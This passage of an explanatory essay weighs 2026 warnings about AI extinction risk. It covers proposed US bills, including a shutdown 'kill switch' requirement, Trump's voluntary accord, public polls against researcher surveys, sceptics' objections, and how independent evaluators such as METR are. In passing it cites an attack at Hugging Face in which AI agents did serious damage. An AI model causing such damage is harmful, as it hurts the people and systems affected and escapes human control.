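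Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who supports the bill, said after Wang's post that Congress could not wait until 2027. The rival AI Kill Switch Act, which has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, is much narrower. Giella explains that it would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down in an emergency.

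President Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI but adopted the term "super intelligence". On 11 September a reporter asked him whether he had concerns about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, adding that his concern was losing the race for AI. He later called the fears a hoax. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV reported that he described it as "morally binding". In October, according to Gizmodo, he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

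Common Dreams explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" as another word for AI. Sanders's bill uses "superintelligence" for machines that do not yet exist and would outclass people in nearly every domain. Both politicians can therefore speak of governing superintelligence even though Trump means today's chatbots. A company could sign Trump's accord without accepting any of the five claims in "machines will surpass and replace us".

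### What the public told pollsters

Two opinion polls seem to show that most Americans share the insiders' fears, but the pollsters asked different questions from the ones researchers answered. The SmarterArticles blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the details of both polls.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 American adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
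| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 American adults | How much risk there is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | The probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, average 18% |

YouGov asked how likely destruction was, while Politico asked about the level of risk. Somebody who puts the chance of destruction at 10% would have to call it unlikely in YouGov's poll but could reasonably call it a moderate or significant risk in Politico's, as people do with a 10% chance of dying in an operation. The median researcher would therefore disagree with the majority in YouGov's poll but quite possibly agree with the majority in Politico's. Neither poll asked for a percentage, so no one can say how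 far apart the public and researchers are.

SmarterArticles writes that the September warnings "did move the numbers", but the rise from 53% to 63% cannot show that, because the wording and the polling company both changed. Pew Research Center polls are better evidence of a trend because they have tracked the same attitude for years. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026, before Coxon resigned. That figure covers all concerns about AI, including jobs and fraud.

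YouGov also found that 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control, ten points more than the share who expected it to destroy humanity. Some people evidently think humanity could survive losing control of AI. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. At least 15% of the sample must have seen a moderate or greater risk but not chosen a pause.

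People have done little about these beliefs. On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Campaigners held a "March Against AI Extinction" there in November. SmarterArticles also cites a March Gallup survey in which healthcare ranked highest of 16 worries, but respondents could not choose AI because it was not on the list. The small marches are better evidence, though they have more than one possible explanation. People may doubt that protest would work, or may say "likely" to a pollster without having thought about it much.

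### The people who were not persuaded

The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September that LeCun still thought language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. The Hugging Face attack does not refute that view, because agents can do serious damage without human-level intelligence. But it weakens his reassurance, based on that view, that nobody was close to building a machine with dangerous objectives. Marcus's complaint in July that executives talk about the singularity without defining it also applies to Wang, who wrote of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans without saying on what scale.

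Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *The Guardian* that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that such stories do not distract ordinary readers, but the experiments did not test legislators. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further than Wachter, writing that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger was "technofascists" using the technology. Governments can use existing systems for surveillance, so she could be right about that danger even if she is wrong about superintelligence. Her claim about superintelligence is a confident one from an eminent scientist in another field, and it needs as much support as Hawking's did.

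Others took Wang's post as the story that a head of superintelligence has to sell, according to Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda*, and one reader asked whether Meta would use the technology to show people better advertisements. Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion on equipment and buildings this year, so it needs investors to believe in the product. Wang also praised Zuckerberg's proposal that companies should use most of their computing power to serve customers, which would suit a company with billions of customers.

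The suspicion that these warnings are advertising fits Coxon badly. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he gained nothing from raising the company's value. Drake Thomas, who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company sold shares to the public. He gives up nothing by making the promise unless someone offers him that trade. Anthropic also planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list dangers in documents for investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or advertising.

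Some critics also describe alarm about AI as a bid for control. Coxon made this charge from inside Anthropic, saying that its staff understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" for a private company to take. Zuckerberg similarly objected to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". He has a commercial reason to object, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. A company that argues AI is too dangerous for others to build needs to explain why it should be trusted more than they are.

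### Who speaks, and who can check

Galanos found that between 2014 and 2018 famous outsiders led the public warnings while AI specialists were largely absent. In 2026 specialists spoke first, and politicians and presenters repeated their warnings. Sanders cited Hinton to justify his proposals, much as officials had once cited Hawking, but Hinton, unlike Hawking, helped invent the technology. Musk is one of the few people prominent in both periods.

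Much of the alarm still comes from a small circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra as three of its most alarmed voices and notes that Christiano and Cotra are married. It describes Christiano's fear that a government might fall within six months as an outlier even among people who worry about existential risk. Hawking, Musk and Gates, who raised the alarm in 2014 and 2015, were not AI researchers. The new group knows the field far better, but its members' views are not independent of one another.

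Sceptics such as Ng and LeCun could answer Hawking in 2015 with a better knowledge of the technology than he had. In 2026 an academic who doubts Anthropic's claims often knows less than the people making them, because the company withholds its newest models and much of its evidence. OpenAI published more detailed data in November and, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

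METR is the nearest thing to an outside check on the AI companies, and it takes no money from them. But it disclosed that one co-author of its report on Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company while working on it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees'. For now, each company decides whether to give such evaluators access.
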